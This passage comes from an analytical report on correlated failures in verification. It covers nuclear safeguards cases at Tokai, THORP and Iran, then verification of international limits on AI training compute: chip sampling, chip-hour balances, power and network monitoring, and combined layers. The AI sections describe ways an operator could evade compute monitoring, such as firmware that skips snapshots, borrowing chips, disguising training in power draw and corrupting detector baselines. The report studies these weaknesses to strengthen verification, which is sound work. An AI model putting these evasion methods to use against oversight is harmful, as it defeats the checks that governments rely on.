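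Nobody could weigh the powder in place, so the operator and the inspectors both had to estimate the amount from the neutrons coming through the glove box walls. That reading depends on where the powder has settled.

Suppose the estimate has a systematic error with a standard deviation of 10%, or 7 kg on a holdup of 70 kg. Even if every other measurement were perfect, a test with a false alarm probability of 5% would detect a loss of 8 kg with a probability of only 0.31. Comparing the operator's figure with the inspectors' would not help if both used the same method.

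The yearly balances can look much more precise. If the holdup grew evenly over six years, the error in each year's balance would be only about 1.2 kg, because the error in the older deposits cancels. A diverter who took 8 kg in a single year would then almost certainly trigger an alarm.

Taking the same 8 kg evenly over six years would be much safer for the diverter. Each year's test would detect the loss with probability 0.31. Because the instrument has the same error every year, all six tests give the same result, and the overall detection probability is also 0.31. An analyst who multiplied the six miss probabilities would wrongly calculate it as 0.89.

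More measurements of the same kind could not have resolved the question, so the operator had to clean out the equipment and recover the plutonium. This reduced the holdup to less than 10 kg by late 1996. A 10% error on 10 kg is only 1 kg.

### THORP: warnings that staff explained away

Around the middle of 2004, a pipe began to leak at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. The pipe was at one of the tanks where the operator measured dissolved fuel for its nuclear material accounts. By April 2005, when a remote camera confirmed the leak, about 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of a closed cell. The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium (20 significant quantities). The cell's steel lining held all of the liquid, and the operator later recovered it.

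The staff had several ways to notice the problem. They could sample the sump in the cell floor and read a gauge that measured the liquid level there. The accountants could compare the fuel entering the plant with the amount measured in the tanks. The sump samples contained uranium, but the gauge did not work properly. A growing discrepancy in the accounts finally led to the camera inspection.

The company's board of inquiry blamed a complacent culture. Staff thought a leak was so unlikely in such a modern plant that they looked for other explanations. The sample and the accounts came from different measurements, whose errors may well have been independent, but the people interpreting them shared the belief that a leak was unlikely.

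Most formulas for detection probability count an alarm as a detection, which assumes that somebody acts on it. If staff dismiss every warning in 30% of cases, adding sensors cannot raise the detection probability above 0.7.

The size of the plant also made the loss harder to notice. In the earlier example of a large plant with an error of 80 kg in the annual balance, the test has only a 0.64 probability of detecting a loss of 160 kg. Closing the balance more often would have helped at THORP, but only if someone had taken the result seriously.

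THORP is weaker evidence about diversion than about how warnings are handled. Nobody was trying to conceal the leak, and the operator had good reason to find it, whereas a diverter would have tampered with the samples or the accounts. But a diverter would also have had to get the plutonium out of a heavily shielded cell, past measures that the leak did not test.

### Iran since 2021: cameras, records and inspections

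The IAEA lost its safeguards measures in Iran in stages. Its June 2026 report to the Board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions*, describes most of them.

| Date | What the IAEA lost | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Visits under the additional protocol, early information about new plants, and access to centrifuge workshops | Iran's decision, after the United States had left the 2015 nuclear agreement |
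| June 2022 | 27 cameras installed under that agreement | Iran's decision |
| June 2025 | All inspections | Israeli and American attacks, after which the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety |
| July 2025 | General cooperation | An Iranian law |
| November 2025 | A two-month-old agreement on how to resume inspections | Iran's decision |
| February 2026 | Inspections at undamaged sites, which had partly resumed | Further American and Israeli attacks |

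Inspectors have since returned only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in June and September 2026. Iran has declared 22 facilities, three of which are reactor units at Bushehr. The IAEA can't verify the status of the other 19.

The IAEA's latest estimate of Iran's enriched uranium is still the one for 13 June 2025, the day the first attacks began. The total was 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60%. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60% material, and the IAEA estimated the rest from operating records. The agency can no longer give the current size, composition or location of the stock.

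By mid-November 2026, the monthly check on the most sensitive material was 17 months overdue. The obstacles that prevented the first check also prevented the rest, so the failures were not independent. If each check had an independent 10% chance of being missed, the chance of missing 17 in a row would be 1 in 10¹⁷.

The losses of 2021 and 2025 also affect each other. A state that wanted to secretly enrich the 60% material further would need the uranium, centrifuges and somewhere to install them. The IAEA has had no access to Iran's centrifuge workshops since February 2021, so it doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. It has not seen the uranium since June 2025.

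Inspectors have also never visited an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. They were due there the next day, when the attacks began. In *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Reuters reported that the agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Under the reporting rule that Iran stopped applying in 2021, Iran should have provided design information as soon as it decided to build the plant.

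An analyst can't treat the chances of detecting the uranium, the centrifuges and the plant as independent, because all three depended on Iran's cooperation. None of this shows that Iran has diverted anything.

#### Danger or refusal

Iran and the Western governments disagree about the cause. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that holding Iran responsible would reverse cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV (*Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

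The attacks clearly came first, and some of the damaged sites may be dangerous to enter, but physical danger can't explain the whole loss. The IAEA also asked for information it could get without entering those sites. It asked Iran for written reports on the damaged facilities and their material, and offered to examine the design of the Isfahan plant at the Tehran headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation. It received neither the reports nor the design information. PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended its enrichment* adds that, by February 2026, Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once.

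Iran's refusal was not independent of the attacks either. The Associated Press reported in November that Iran was worried about the confidentiality of IAEA information, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear programme. A state that fears another attack has a reason to withhold the location of its uranium, whether or not it intends to build a weapon. The same threat can therefore prevent inspections and stop records from reaching the IAEA.

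#### What still works

The IAEA can use commercial satellite images without Iran's permission. In February 2026, it told Iran that it had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched up to 20% and 60%. The images could not show what the vehicles carried, so the agency asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran referred to the attacks and did not provide access. A measure that survives the common cause may therefore detect activity without showing what it is.

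Regaining access would not immediately restore inspectors' earlier confidence. At 60% enrichment, a significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium. If inspectors returned and could account for only 90% of the 440.9 kg, the missing 44 kg would be slightly more than a significant quantity. The attacks might have destroyed, scattered or buried it, or someone might have taken it. Inspectors could not tell which of these had happened by measuring the remaining uranium.

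### Which causes the calculations included

The four cases involve different kinds of common cause, and the probability calculations cover them unevenly.

| Common cause | Example | What the calculations cover |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Neutron measurements of the holdup at Tokai | Shared measurement errors, if analysts know how large they are |
| Data | Iraq's declaration, and the reading of warnings at THORP | Errors that several statistics share, but not missing entries or dismissed warnings |
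| Physical access | Bombed sites in Iran, and material in Ukraine that inspectors can't reach | Strata that inspectors could not measure, but not the loss of a whole site |
| The state's consent | Iran's decisions in 2021 and 2025 | Nothing |

Shared equipment error is the best covered. The IAEA's 1982 manual includes it in the variance of the material balance, so a calculation for Tokai could have included the error in the holdup. The difficulty at Tokai was finding out how large that error was.

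For a plant that is absent from the records, analysts have only the detection probabilities used in path analysis, which come mostly from judgement.

Inspectors can lose access even when a state consents to inspections. The EU praises Ukraine's cooperation, yet inspectors can't verify some of the country's declared material because of conditions outside Ukraine's control. In North Korea, the government itself ended inspections, without a war. The IAEA could not carry out any verification there from the end of 2002 until July 2007, and it lost access again in April 2009. Since then it has watched the Yongbyon reactor site by satellite, but without access it could not confirm whether the reactor was running.

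The IAEA's formulas for sampling and material balances, the inspection games, the path models and the IAEA's current planning procedure all assume that inspectors can use the planned measures. The planning procedure allows for a state that has never accepted an additional protocol, but its performance targets do not include the probability that a state will stop honouring its existing agreement.

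Withdrawal of consent could reasonably be left out here, because it is visible at once and so does not produce a missed diversion in the usual sense. In Iraq, the inspectors believed their checks were working and the IAEA reported nothing wrong, whereas in Iran the agency knew from the first day what it could no longer see, and said so. In a resolution with the same title as the June report (2026), passed by 21 votes to 3 with ten abstentions, the Board repeated that the IAEA can't verify that Iran has diverted no nuclear material.

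An analyst can reflect this difference by allowing for a third outcome besides detecting or missing a diversion, in which the state ends cooperation before the measures can detect it. Suppose a state is diverting material, this third outcome has a 5% chance, and otherwise the measures together detect the diversion with probability 0.99.

| Result | Probability |
|---|---|
| The measures detect the diversion | 0.9405 |
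| They operate but miss it | 0.0095 |
| Inspectors can't reach a conclusion | 0.05 |

The IAEA is more than five times as likely to reach no conclusion as to miss a diversion, and an extra camera or seal can't reduce the chance of reaching no conclusion if it needs the same consent. The 5% is also hard to defend, because a state can choose when to end cooperation. It can wait until it has enough material for a weapon, then expel the inspectors and finish building it before other governments can respond. Deterring this strategy depends on how governments react to the refusal, which the safeguards calculations can't predict.

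### How far the cases can be generalised

The four cases became known in unusual ways. Iraq's programme was exposed because Iraq lost a war and had to accept far more intrusive inspections. The holdup at Tokai became a public issue because a campaigning group published it. Any list of such cases would omit a state that diverted material without being detected.

Cases also attract attention because several measures failed. When a seal breaks and a camera shows that a forklift hit it, inspectors resolve the matter and few people hear of it. A collection of famous failures would therefore suggest that measures nearly always fail together, and a collection of resolved anomalies would have the opposite bias.

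Even the open cases, in which nobody disputes that inspections stopped, do not give a usable rate. North Korea and Iran are two of about 190 states with safeguards, or 1%, and two of the five states that Larrimore lists as having raised serious compliance concerns, or 40%. The second group is more relevant to a planner, but it is very small, and Larrimore chose these states because something had gone wrong.

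A single case is enough to show that one decision can remove cameras, records and inspections together, so any model that makes this practically impossible is wrong. How likely such a decision is in another state remains a matter of judgement.

The IAEA could provide much better evidence about equipment breakdowns by publishing how often each device in a pair failed and how often both failed together. Suppose two devices were used together for 10,000 inspection periods, and each failed in 100 of them. If the failures were independent, both devices would be expected to fail in one period. If both failed in ten, the correlation would be only 0.09, but joint failures would be ten times as common as multiplying their individual failure rates predicts. These records would not cover deliberate tampering, because inspectors would have recorded both devices as working if a state had defeated them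 without leaving evidence.

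## Sampling chips and accounting for computation under an AI agreement

Several groups have proposed international agreements, partly modelled on nuclear safeguards, to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems. Training such a system takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues for treating these chips like enriched uranium, because governments can directly control physical objects but not algorithms or data. Inspectors might then sample chips as they sample drums of uranium, and account for chip time as they account for plutonium.

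### What inspectors would need to detect

An agreement could limit how many chips a state makes or holds, how large a training run may be, or what a data centre may do. The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four draft agreements that set a ceiling on this number. One would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, another above 10²⁵, and two above 10²⁷.

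Many proposals count chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it sustains 40% of that rate in training, the lowest ceiling corresponds to about 80 H100s running for a year, the middle one to 790 and the highest to 79,000. These amounts are the closest equivalent to a significant quantity, but they are much less settled. The drafts' ceilings differ by a factor of 1,000, compared with a factor of about eight between Cochran's and the IAEA's figures for plutonium.

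The right amount also shrinks over time, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) puts the current improvement at a factor of three a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in two years.

| Nuclear safeguards | Possible counterpart for AI |
|---|---|
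| Significant quantity | Enough chip time for a banned training run |
| Item | A chip with a serial number |
| Stratum | Chips of one model that inspectors can check in the same way |
| Defect | A declared chip that is missing, replaced by a dummy, tampered with or used for undeclared work |
| Material balance area | A data centre |
| Material unaccounted for | Chip-hours that verified use, idle time and losses do not explain |
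| Timeliness goal | Detection before a hidden training run finishes |

The last row has no fixed value. At 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s need about 290 days for 10²⁵ operations, 10,000 need 29 days and 100,000 need three days. A state that misuses a large declared data centre could therefore finish between monthly checks. Late detection is also less useful than it is for plutonium, which inspectors might still find and remove, because the owner of a trained model can copy it without leaving a trace.

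### Shavit's plan of 2023

Shavit (2023) proposed an early plan for sampling chips in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* Each chip's firmware, or built-in software, would save snapshots of the chip's memory at random times. During training, the memory holds part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The chip would keep a short cryptographic fingerprint of each snapshot, and the owner would keep a transcript of the training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. Inspectors would draw chips at random, read the fingerprints and test whether following the transcript produces the fingerprinted weights. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, so that inspectors know which ones exist.

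Shavit calculates the sample size much as the IAEA does. If chips save a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip used in a banned run has a probability of 1 − e⁻³, or 0.95, of saving at least one in a month. This is an identification probability, because inspectors who select a chip without a snapshot find no evidence. For a stock of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need about 232,000 checks a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a run of 10²⁵ operations within 30 days. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that takes 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

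Sampling would now require more checks. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, which would double the number of checks if Shavit's other assumptions stayed the same. A ceiling of 10²⁴ operations would increase that number another tenfold, to about 4.7 million checks a year.

The plan also depends on the firmware that takes the snapshots. An owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its protections, but Shavit expects most such attacks to damage the chip visibly. Each altered chip is a separate defect that a random sample can find. A chipmaker that cooperates with the state could sign firmware that skips the snapshots. This would leave no marks and would affect every chip at once. Hundreds of thousands of older chips also lacked the necessary security features in 2023.

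Since 2025, researchers have therefore looked for evidence that does not come from the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding network taps and power sensors outside the chips and re-running random parts of the declared work. Other researchers have since measured how much can be inferred from power readings, and estimated how many buildings inspectors would have to search for hidden chips.

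### A random sample of declared chips

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips, and 1,000 of them are missing or falsified. The IAEA's formula gives a sample of 230 chips for a detection probability of 0.9. If each check recognises a defect only half the time, independently of the others, inspectors need to sample 460. The result is very different if the checks share a fault, such as firmware that lets a dummy chip respond like a real one.

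| Chips checked | Every check recognises a defect | Each check recognises a defect half the time, independently | One fault blinds every check half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 460 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.495 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last column, checking the entire stock raises the detection probability only five percentage points above the level reached after the first 230 checks. If the state knows the fault is present, the detection probability is zero for any sample size. Inspectors would gain more from checking some of the chips by another method, such as opening the server to look for a dummy.

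In Shavit's procedure, inspectors check that the chip's serial number matches the one they drew, read the stored fingerprints and look for tampering. They can do this on site, or the owner can ship the chip to a neutral place, since chips usually sit in servers that are easy to remove. Shipping protects the owner's secrets, but it also makes borrowing easier. If a drawn chip is in a hidden data centre, the owner can fetch it and send it in, and the inspectors would find nothing wrong even though they had selected a defect. Visiting the declared location soon after the draw is a better test of whether a chip is where it should be.

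The required sample depends on the size of the stock the missing chips could come from. Finding 1,000 defects among 20.2 million chips would take about 46,500 checks. Repeating this every month would take about 560,000 checks a year.

### Chips missing from the list

Sampling a declared list cannot detect undeclared chips. A complete registry is easiest to build for new chips, because only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the memory they need. Existing chips are harder to trace. Of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, public information links 15.7 million to an owner, but identified data centres house only 15% of the total. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That many chips would be more than enough for any of the banned runs.

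Physical searches work best for large sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably reveal a data centre of about 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to conceal it, because it draws 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container and looks like ordinary commercial equipment.

A developer can also spread one training run over many small sites. This is why *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would require registration of any cluster of more than 16 H100s. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 uses about as much electricity as 20 American households, and that 235,000 commercial and industrial sites in the United States are large enough to hide one. A hidden run of 10²⁶ operations would need about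 130 such clusters to finish within two years.

Here inspectors can sample buildings instead of chips. By the same formula, a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within the two years takes about 2,650 random inspections a year. Smaller illegal runs are again harder to detect. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only 13 clusters, so inspectors would have to make about 24,000 inspections a year, not far below the 30,000 that the American workplace safety agency carries out annually.

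These figures assume that an inspector always recognises a cluster on a visit. If inspectors recognised only half the clusters they visited, they would need about twice as many visits. The list of 235,000 sites also assumes that a cluster uses no more than a fifth of its host's electricity, because a larger share would be noticeable. Parshall limits the result to a country where inspectors can trust the electricity data, and excludes sites with their own generators. A government that hides clusters could also falsify its utilities' records, so an international inspectorate could not simply adopt these numbers.

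### A balance for chip-hours

Declared chips can also do undeclared work. To detect it, inspectors could close a balance for each data centre:

unexplained chip-hours = available chip-hours − verified use − idle time − losses.

Losses would include repairs and failed jobs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this idea compute accounting, in which a data centre's operator shows that too little chip time remains for a violation.

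In a year, 100,000 chips can provide 876 million chip-hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the unexplained amount has a standard error of 1% of that total. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the smallest gap that can be detected with 95% probability is 3.29% of the total, or about 29 million chip-hours. About 3,300 chips running all year would provide that many.

Those chips could do about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above two of the three proposed ceilings. To detect a run of 10²⁵ operations, inspectors would need a standard error of about 0.24%, or 0.024% for a stock of a million chips. As at large plutonium plants, the error grows with the size of the operation while the amount inspectors want to detect stays the same.

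Existing records would not supply all the terms needed to account for computation. Computing centres commonly charge by the node-hour, and *Core Hours and Carbon Credits* (2025) points out that this charges users for everything they reserve, even if they need only a little of it. The bill is therefore the same whether a reserved machine was idle or doing hidden work.

An operator can also make the balance close with false entries. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to spend 80% of its computing on inference (running finished models for users) and 20% on training, when the entire data centre is training one model. No chip-hours are missing from the accounts, just as no plutonium is missing from them after a diversion into D. Only an independent check of what the chips were doing could reveal the false claim.

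### How large the errors are

Current methods cannot come close to the 1% in the illustration. To convert declared work into chip-hours, inspectors need to know how efficiently the chips ran. Baker and colleagues report utilisation from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the hardware. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes 6.9 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation and 9.3 million at 30%. If inspectors assume 40% and an honest operator achieved 30%, the difference looks like 264 chips doing hidden work all year.

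Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an operator declares a run of 10²⁵ operations, but the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵ because of this repetition. If an inspector allows for this difference, a dishonest operator could hide undeclared work equal to half the declared amount.

Operators can also hide work from power readings, even though every operation uses energy. The energy per operation depends on the number format and on the values being multiplied, and the operator controls both. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much work could be hidden from a power reading on Nvidia A100 chips. In one test, they ran the declared work on values that needed little energy and used the energy saved to run hidden work in a format that needed less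 energy per operation. The total energy matched that of a run without hidden work, but the hidden work came to as much as 41% of the chip's capacity.

They also calculated an upper limit on the hidden work that inspectors cannot exclude. This limit can exceed 100% of capacity because capacity is defined for the declared format, and hidden work may run in a faster one.

| What inspectors know, cumulatively | Upper limit on hidden work, as a share of capacity |
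|---|---|
| Total energy and the declared number format | 116% |
| The energy the declared work needs, from re-running it at the same clock speed and with the same memory use | 34% |
| That any hidden work resembles two AI workloads measured in the study | 7.1% |
| That the chip was never in its cold, idle state | 5.9% |

Even the last figure is larger than the 3.3% in the illustration, and it holds only if every condition in the table is met. Inspectors have no deployable way to observe the clock speed independently, and without such an observation, re-running the work leaves the limit at about 100%. They also cannot check the assumption about the hidden work that lowers the figure from 34% to 7.1%.

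These limits apply to a single chip, and Kimpson and colleagues leave open how they extend to a whole data centre. There is little reason to expect the errors to average out, because an operator who uses the trick on one chip can use it on all of them. The hidden work would then grow in proportion to the number of chips, as a calibration error would.

#### Recognising the type of work

Inspectors can also measure how a chip's power varies over time, which may show what kind of work it is doing. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current to one chip during permitted work and trained a detector to flag anything different. On the test day, it detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if each of 100,000 chips had a false alarm every 8.8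 hours, inspectors would receive about 11,000 an hour. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, but inspectors could not investigate that many anomalies.

Corrupted recordings of permitted work could cause the same fault across chips. The detector's alarm threshold was based on about 28 minutes of these recordings. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to them, the detector missed every part of one disguised training run and raised no extra alarms on permitted work. It still flagged ordinary training almost every time, so it would have appeared to work in a routine test. An operator who can corrupt the recordings once may be able to do so for every chip, and longer monitoring would not reveal the corruption.

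A single meter for the whole building would be simpler. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that, in simulations, five minutes of readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false alarm probability of 1%. Training with the best disguise escaped detection up to 73% of the time. If misses were independent across the 288 five-minute periods in a day, the chance of missing that training in all of them would be about 1 in 10³⁹, but up to 13% of disguised runs escaped in the simulated day-long test. Part of the difference comes from that test's stricter limit on false alarms, and part probably comes from the disguise, which lasts all day and affects every reading.

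Kimpson and colleagues found that disguising small-scale training took 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a run that would normally take 10²⁵ operations would need between 1.9 and 3.7 × 10²⁵, which would leave a larger gap in the chip-hour balance. Hiding a run from the meter would therefore make it easier to detect from the balance, but only if the balance were much more accurate than it is now.

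Network taps could add information about what chips send each other, but Baker and colleagues list analyzing that data as an unsolved problem.

### No material to measure again

Chips, like fuel assemblies, are physical items that inspectors can count, number, seal and find again. Computation is harder to check afterwards. If inspectors doubt a plutonium balance, they can ask the operator to clean out the equipment, as at Tokai, and measure what is there. Computation leaves no material to measure later, because the electricity it uses turns into heat.

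Electricity does obey a balance, since what enters a network must equal what leaves it, apart from small losses. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro compared readings at different points of its network to locate illegal cannabis growers, and cut annual electricity theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each grower used about as much power as a cluster of 16 H100s.

A data centre with 100,000 H100s draws about 100 megawatts before cooling. An electricity meter with an error of 0.5% would be wrong by 500 kilowatts, about what 500 of the chips draw. The main difficulty in a balance of computation is converting energy into operations, where the operator can hide far more than in the meter's error.

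Inspectors can re-run a piece of declared work to check its result. A match shows that the record is consistent, but not that the chips did nothing else. An operator could also copy a record and claim to have done the same work twice, leaving chip time free for hidden work. Baker and colleagues suggest searching the records for near-duplicates. Copying a record resembles borrowing material between nuclear plants, except that the operator does not have to move anything.

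Random sampling is also poor at detecting some altered records. An operator can join the records of two training runs and present them as a single run, in which only one transition is false. If inspectors re-run 50 of 1,000 segments, they have a 5% chance of including that transition. Baker and colleagues therefore favour testing every segment with little computation over testing a few thoroughly.

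Shavit's fingerprints come closest to physical evidence, because the chip records them during the work and the owner can't alter them later without defeating the chip's security. Shavit considers it plausible, but not proven, that an owner couldn't invent a false training history that leads to the same weights. If so, inspectors can use a fingerprint as a fixed reference for checking the owner's records. But the firmware has to save the fingerprint, so a firmware fault would remove this evidence from every chip in the sample.

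## Combining layers in AI verification, and which safeguards rules carry over

Recent proposals for AI verification combine chip-based measures with monitoring devices outside the chips, inspections, intelligence and reports from staff. To calculate an overall detection probability, an analyst would again have to know whether these measures tend to miss the same violations.

### Six layers

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work took place as declared, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no other work, and that the state has no hidden data centres. A layer is a set of similar measures that covers all four tasks, so each layer could in principle verify an agreement on its own.

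| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips sign records of the work they have done | Design flaws and untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Separate devices record a sample of the data that chips exchange | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Sensors measure activity, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Limited precision |
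| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States gather evidence by their own means | Other parties can't easily check it |

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". They argue this from a literature review, interviews with 18 experts and an outline of a plausible defence against every form of evasion they identified. They report no test of two layers against the same violation, and they write that many of the technologies "have yet to be built or stress-tested".

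The layers that rely on people are the least independent, because whistleblowing, interviews and much intelligence work all need someone who knows about the violation to reveal it. Even within one layer, the probability of a report depends on whether people decide independently. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model. If a violation involved that many people, and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the probability that at least one would do so is 0.94. With 20 people, it would be 0.18. If all 287 faced the same pressure and made the same choice, it would be 0.01.

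Dependence can also help inspectors. Changing a chip's design normally requires approval from several levels of staff, so a state that compromises its chips creates potential witnesses. Suppose the chips' security features miss a violation with probability 0.1, and staff stay silent with probability 0.5. Treating these as independent gives a joint miss probability of 0.05. But if the chips miss a violation only when staff have helped to alter them, and those staff stay silent with probability 0.3, the joint probability is 0.03.

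Some measures in one layer depend on another layer working first. Baker and colleagues suggest chips that block prohibited work, which would make a hidden data centre useless to its owner. But inspectors would first have to find the chip factories, and perhaps the older data centres, probably through satellite images and human sources. The chip layer is therefore only a partial backup for the search for hidden sites.

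### Two approaches with a common base

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) makes a narrower claim about independence. It describes two ways for a state to show that its computations followed the rules without revealing its data. Both produce cryptographic commitments, short strings that let someone prove later that a piece of data has not changed. One uses security features already present in some AI chips to produce the commitments, and the other uses new hardware on the network. The state later supplies the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides have checked, where software compares the data with the commitments and checks whether the computations followed the rules.

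Harack and colleagues think states could run the two approaches in parallel, as independent mechanisms "backed by different roots of trust", meaning that each would have a different basis for showing that a commitment is genuine. But they also say both approaches need commitments, the neutral data centre, inspection and monitoring of hardware, and very strong security.

If each approach misses a violation with probability 0.1, and 0.03 of that 0.1 comes from a flaw in the neutral data centre that defeats both, the probability that both miss it is 0.035, compared with 0.01 if they were independent.

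The study distinguishes between compound verification, in which measures make up for each other's weaknesses, and parallel verification, in which they work separately. This difference affects how to calculate the combined detection probability. If a network tap works only while guards protect it, the guards do not count as a second chance of detection.

Harack and colleagues are also more doubtful about measures that rely on people. They expect whistleblower programmes to help in open settings such as academic research, but not in military or secret government projects, because a state has many ways to influence its own staff. If they are right, some of Baker and colleagues' six layers would add little to the verification of the projects that matter most.

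They judge that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. In April 2026 Harack wrote in Lawfare that verifying AI agreements is possible but not trivial.

### Devices that check each other

Newer designs make independence a requirement for the builders. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data centre. The taps fingerprint all the traffic, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any fingerprint.

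Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a complete system built around such taps. It requires "no single chain of trust", so at least three computers examine the data the auditor demands. The inspected state trusts one of them, the inspecting state another and a third party the last, and they have different hardware, software and supply chains. If their results differ, no result leaves the room and the disagreement triggers an investigation.

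Cankaya writes that this works only if the computers do not have the same vulnerabilities or share too much code. It is not yet clear whether engineers can meet that condition. Cankaya calls for engineering validation and red-teaming, in which experts try to defeat the system, and reports no joint test of the layers.

The inspected state's own computer can't count towards detecting that state's violations, so only the other two do. If those two share a flaw, the state may be able to defeat both at once, as with two seals of the same type.

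Cankaya also argues that a state violating in secret is easier to stop than an open attacker, because it has to avoid detection every time. If a violation takes 1,000 separate computations, and inspectors have an independent 1% chance of detecting each, they will almost certainly detect at least one. But Cankaya notes that a state could test an evasion in private and use it only if it proved reliable, in which case the 1,000 attempts at detection would no longer be independent and would succeed or fail together.

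Some proposals use "layer" to mean something other than redundancy. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the layers are domestic regulation, bilateral enforcement and multilateral treaty verification. Governments build them in that order, each on the one before. A weakness in the hardware tracking set up for bilateral enforcement could therefore carry over into the treaty system.

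### What the layers share

The table compares six kinds of measure by what they depend on. Attestation is a chip's signed statement about what it has run, and the host is the state or company that operates the data centre.

| Measure | Chip vendor | Key that signs the firmware | Records from the host | Host's consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-chip attestation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network taps | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
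| Power sensors and re-running | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inspection of chips and sites | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | No | No | Partly | Mostly |
| National intelligence | No | No | No | No |

Several entries depend on the design. The strongest taps need changes to networking hardware that can come packaged with the AI chips, while simpler taps can come from other suppliers. Inspectors may want to re-run work on the same type of chip the host used, and a flaw in that type of chip could then also affect the check. Chip inspections use the vendor's serial numbers and the host's list. Whistleblower programmes work best if staff can see what their employer has declared and meet inspectors regularly. This requires cooperation, although a person can sometimes leave and talk without it.

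On-chip attestation and simple network taps could count as independent against a flaw in the chips or a stolen signing key. They are not independent against incomplete records, because both rely on the host to supply the data behind the commitments. Taps and power sensors have the same limitation because, although they measure different things, inspectors compare both results with the host's account of its work.

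A whistleblower programme and a technical measure have little in common except that both depend on the state's consent, so they could count as separate while the state cooperates. National intelligence is the only measure in the table that shares none of the four dependencies with the others, and the only one that would remain fully available if a state ended cooperation, as Iran did.

Pairs that count as separate in this sense are not known to share any of the four common failures in the table. That is enough to treat them as two devices, but not to multiply their miss probabilities, because they could still fail together. For example, a state's general secrecy might defeat both a foreign intelligence service and a whistleblower programme.

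### Safeguards rules and their conditions

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines what each of the IAEA's tools could offer AI verification. The IAEA's methods for combining results need the same scrutiny, because each is valid only under certain conditions.

#### Multiply only after separate draws or measurements

Multiplication carries over best to random sampling. In Cankaya's system, inspectors receive the fingerprints before they choose which data to demand, much as a nuclear operator commits to a list of items before inspectors draw a sample. If 1% of the records contain a violation, 300 random checks have a 0.95 probability of including at least one such record, however many records there are.

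That figure is a detection probability only if every check detects any violation in its sample, and one fault in the checking software could affect all the checks. Inspectors who use the same software at ten data centres can multiply the chances that their samples contain no violation, but not the chances that the software misses one.

#### Model shared data jointly

Suppose inspectors estimate a data centre's computation from its power use and again from its network traffic. Both estimates rely on the same assumption about how efficiently the chips ran, which gives them a shared error of 3% of the total. Each estimate also has an independent error of 1%.

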